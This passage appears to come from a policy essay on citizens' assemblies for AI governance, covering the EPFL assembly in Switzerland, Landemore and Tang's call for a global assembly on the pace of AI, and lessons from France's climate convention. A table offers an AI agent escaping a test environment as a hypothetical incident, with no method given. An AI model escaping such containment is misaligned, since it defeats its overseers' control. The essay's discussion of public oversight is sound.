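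With superintelligence, everyone has something to lose, so nobody is disinterested in that sense. Evans and Plows require only people who have not committed themselves, though even these may be hard to find. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. However, people who give a pollster an opinion can still be open to argument.

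### The EPFL assembly

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and researchers from the University of Geneva held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the method in detail. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and 734 people answered a survey about AI. Of these, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them.

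Only about one in 40 of the people invited was available for selection. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the survey and 49% of the volunteers. The organisers adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population, and graduates made up 37.5% of the final assembly. The organisers balanced the draw by age, sex, education and politics, but not by attitudes to AI, although the survey had asked about them. The assembly's 40 members could therefore have been more enthusiastic about AI than the wider population, or more worried about it.

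With no fixed question to answer, the participants spent two weekends identifying the issues that mattered most to them, setting objectives and writing proposals for politicians and society at large. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI developed, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke on the second day. By that evening the participants had eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third day by merging some and dropping one as a separate topic.

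The participants finished with 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI providers and users, a task force against cybercrime, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person.

None of the proposals deals with superintelligence. The preamble comes closest, with participants calling AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanting limits on the decisions AI systems make by themselves. In the survey beforehand, however, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% who were as concerned about job losses. When respondents could name up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of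 the answers, and protecting workers received 9.1%.

The assembly nevertheless devoted one of its five issues to work and none to loss of control. The participants may have preferred problems that Switzerland could address. They may also have followed the experts' lead, since the EPFL AI Center's account of the first day's talks does not mention loss of control. An organiser could test whether the talks influenced the choice of issues by giving a second group an extra hour on loss of control and comparing the two groups' proposals.

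The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, funded it jointly with a foundation and supplied the main expert. One proposal is for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL named as an example of a possible recipient. In the exit survey, participants reported on average that their view of AI had become more favourable.

This does not show that the centre manipulated anyone. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such assemblies, designed and ran the process, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. A university was a sensible host, since 57% of respondents in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. People may also like AI more once they understand it. But participants can judge only whether a speaker seems fair, and they may not notice a topic that nobody raised. Their trust in universities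 would make an omission harder to spot, so a centre that develops AI should probably let someone else choose the experts.

### Other assemblies in 2025 and 2026

Most other recent assemblies and juries have also considered AI that already exists or soon could. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, such as those a lender might use to assess an applicant. Stanford compared the participants with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of that month's news. The published EPFL results include no such comparison.

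It is hard to find a group chosen by lot that has considered the risk of losing control of AI. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* records a discussion among a few interested people, not a sample of the public, about whether regulators should intervene in the design of AI to keep it under control. One member replied that the problem lay in governance rather than design, and asked whether the public would have access to the systems' code. The same inquiry's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (Peace Magazine, 2026) includes a proposal for a global assembly chosen by lot, whose members would serve for at most two or three years and give several hours a week.

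There is therefore little evidence of what ordinary people would say about superintelligence after hearing both sides. The EPFL participants had a warmer view of AI, but they were judging a technology they could use at home, not superintelligence.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Eleven days later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued that companies and governments could not slow down merely by agreeing to. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. If every hunter stays at their post, they catch a stag and eat for days. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the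 stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so one leaves only out of fear that another will.

The argument is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose a government values a shared slowdown at 10 and racing at 4, whatever its rival does. Slowing down while the rival races is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will slow down, the government does better to slow down when

10*p* > 4,

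or when *p* is above 40%. Nobody has to force it. It needs only good evidence that the other side is keeping its promise.

Landemore and Tang think such evidence needs verification and a witness all parties believe. Amodei and Altman had promised to give independent evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have. Landemore and Tang reply that if the companies hire the evaluators and define the thresholds for danger, a rival government has little reason to believe the results. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

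The argument depends on what governments want. Suppose the same government valued a lead over a rival that had slowed down at 12. It would then do better to race in either case, getting 12 instead of 10 if the rival slows down and 4 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trustworthy witness does not help. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang's best answer is that a lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that believed this would be in a stag hunt again, but whether it is true is largely a technical question on which researchers disagree.

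A global assembly would also depend on others for its facts. Its members could not inspect a model themselves, so they would have to decide whether to believe the evaluators. The members' main advantage is that they would not work for any of the parties, but even this independence would be hard to guarantee in countries where the government can punish people for what they say.

No one could convene such an assembly quickly, either. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) asked the United Nations to commission one in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global assembly was being set up but would start with climate change. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring such assemblies into international negotiations, was still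 designing a toolkit for local ones.

### Speed

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from August 2026, Landemore writes that a global series of in-person meetings would be best if humanity had a few years, but that it may not have them. She would start with a consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each month. The consultation would use the companies' models to ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and then to draft a statement within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could then amend or replace the text.

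Some parts of this have worked on a smaller scale. In 2022 Meta and Stanford organised online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in one week.

But the fastest step is also the one AI companies would control most closely. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries and tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists worldwide. She suggests having several models draft the text in dialogue to leave a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all of them. She wants the United Nations to make sure that companies do not end up owning the process.

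Evans and Plows would also object, because they hold that a mass exercise cannot give people enough information for a considered judgement. A chatbot could explain the issues as it asked its questions, but then one of the companies under discussion would supply both the evidence and the questionnaire. Landemore's first step is therefore closer to a very large survey than to an assembly, and it omits anyone who does not use the companies' products.

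Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes that several juries work at the same time on safety, the economy, rights and shared global resources, and that another jury resolve conflicts between them. Existing panels could meet again at short notice, without months of recruitment. But members who serve for years may develop commitments, and Evans and Plows value the lack of them.

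### Tang's tables of ten

Tang has run an assembly on a narrower AI problem. In 2024 fraudsters were using deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) in online advertisements in Taiwan. Tang recalls that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, then chose 447 people who matched the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system transcribed and summarised the discussions, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds.

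Tang describes a single rule: a table could put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with. Drastic proposals therefore went no further than the table that heard them. The rule rewards people who look for common ground, and probably suited a problem like fraud, which hardly anybody defends.

The rule would matter much more in an assembly on superintelligence. If a share *q* of the population cannot accept a proposal, and nobody changes their mind, the chance that a random table of ten contains no objector is

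(1 − *q*)¹⁰.

When 10% of people object to a proposal, the chance that nobody at a table objects is 35%, so about 15 of the 44 tables would put it forward. When 36% object, the chance is 1.2%, and the expected number of tables is about a half. Probably no table would put forward a ban that almost two-thirds of people supported, or a proposal to race ahead. But if neither is put forward, companies continue as before, though no table has agreed to that either. An organiser who used the rule would have to ask each table whether it could live with doing nothing.

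Organisers' own views also matter. In a talk in Tokyo in July 2026, Tang favoured many small, local AI systems over superintelligence (transcript on archive.tw, 2026). That is a reasonable opinion, but an assembly on the subject would need organisers who disagree with one another. In a conversation with Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, published by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, Tang also acknowledges that selection by lot is limited because most people never receive an invitation. Those people have to trust a result they had no part in.

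### Which decisions suit an assembly

An August 2026 essay by Xiyue, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance into four tasks. The table gives an example of each.

| Task | Would an assembly suit it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what a society values | Yes | How much risk of losing control people would accept for faster medical progress |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | No, because the work is urgent, specialised and sometimes secret | How an AI agent escaped from a test environment |
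| Choosing an emergency response | Only by setting limits beforehand | When officials may order a company to switch off a model |
| Reviewing what institutions did | Yes | Whether the officials kept within those limits |

Xiyue's division is similar to Collins and Evans's phases, but it also accounts for the time an assembly needs. An assembly that takes six months can't help on the day of an accident, but it can decide in advance what officials may do then. This answers the objection about speed better than trying to make assemblies as fast as AI companies. It works only if the people setting the limits can roughly foresee the kind of emergency.

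The review task depends on diagnosis more than the table implies. To judge whether a company restarted its training too early, members need to know what caused the accident, and they will have to choose between experts who explain it differently. They could still do useful work, much as a court jury does with medical evidence, but they would need the company's internal records as well as its account.

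People also need some facts to state their values. A person might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe but refuse a 1 in 10 chance. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ by more than that, so an assembly could make its recommendation conditional, for example by naming the level of risk above which development should stop. Experts would then argue about how high the risk is, with the public having already decided what should follow from the answer.

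### Dependence on experts

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate shows how experts can influence an assembly even when its members are determined to be independent. As Ter-Minassian (2025) recounts in *Democratizing AI Governance*, 150 people chosen by lot met for seven sessions over several months, beginning in 2019. The government asked them how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice. Legal and technical experts helped them turn their ideas into draft laws.

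Some members felt that the experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with what the members wanted. Activists lobbied members near the building. The public sent in more than a thousand suggestions online, but the members had too little time to consider them properly.

Members' complaints do not prove that the experts behaved badly, since an expert who says that a measure would hardly reduce emissions may be right. Members often cannot tell good advice from steering, because in both cases a specialist tells them that their idea will not work.

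Evans and Plows recommend witnesses with a range of views, so that each can point out what the others omit. Hearing a range of views can mislead people when specialists largely agree, as balanced press coverage of the MMR vaccine did. This is less of a danger with superintelligence, because the leading researchers are divided. Organisers could also let members call their own witnesses after the first hearings. At EPFL, for instance, a participant worried about uncontrollable AI could have asked to hear from someone who studies it.

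### What governments do with the recommendations

The French convention produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised that they would go "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. According to Ter-Minassian, most did not take effect in their original form, and the government weakened several important ones in its 2021 climate law.

This is the best-known example of a government disregarding an assembly, but it is not a complete failure. The law drew on the convention's work, and members of parliament have a right to reject what 150 unelected people propose. Macron's promise caused much of the damage. The convention's members would have had less reason to feel cheated if he had promised only to answer each proposal publicly and give reasons for refusing it.

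Other governments have done more with the results. An Irish assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters ended it in a 2018 referendum. In July 2024, a few months after Tang's assembly, Taiwan passed a law against online fraud that required large platforms to identify their advertisers. Paris has a permanent citizens' assembly whose members draft measures with the city's elected councillors, and it is one of the cases in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In all three places, the assembly had an official role and politicians were already prepared to act on the subject.

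Landemore does not expect a global assembly to legally bind governments. She compares its text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. The comparison is less encouraging for a decision about the pace of AI development, since the declaration gained influence slowly and many governments still violate it. Landemore also suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies.

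The American government would be the hardest to persuade. Hendrix reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown although most people in the polls favoured one. An assembly that also favoured a slowdown would add the judgement of people who had studied the arguments, which might persuade some members of Congress. It would probably not persuade a president who already knows he disagrees with the public. The EPFL assembly had even less leverage, because the university convened it on its own initiative and no public authority had promised to respond.
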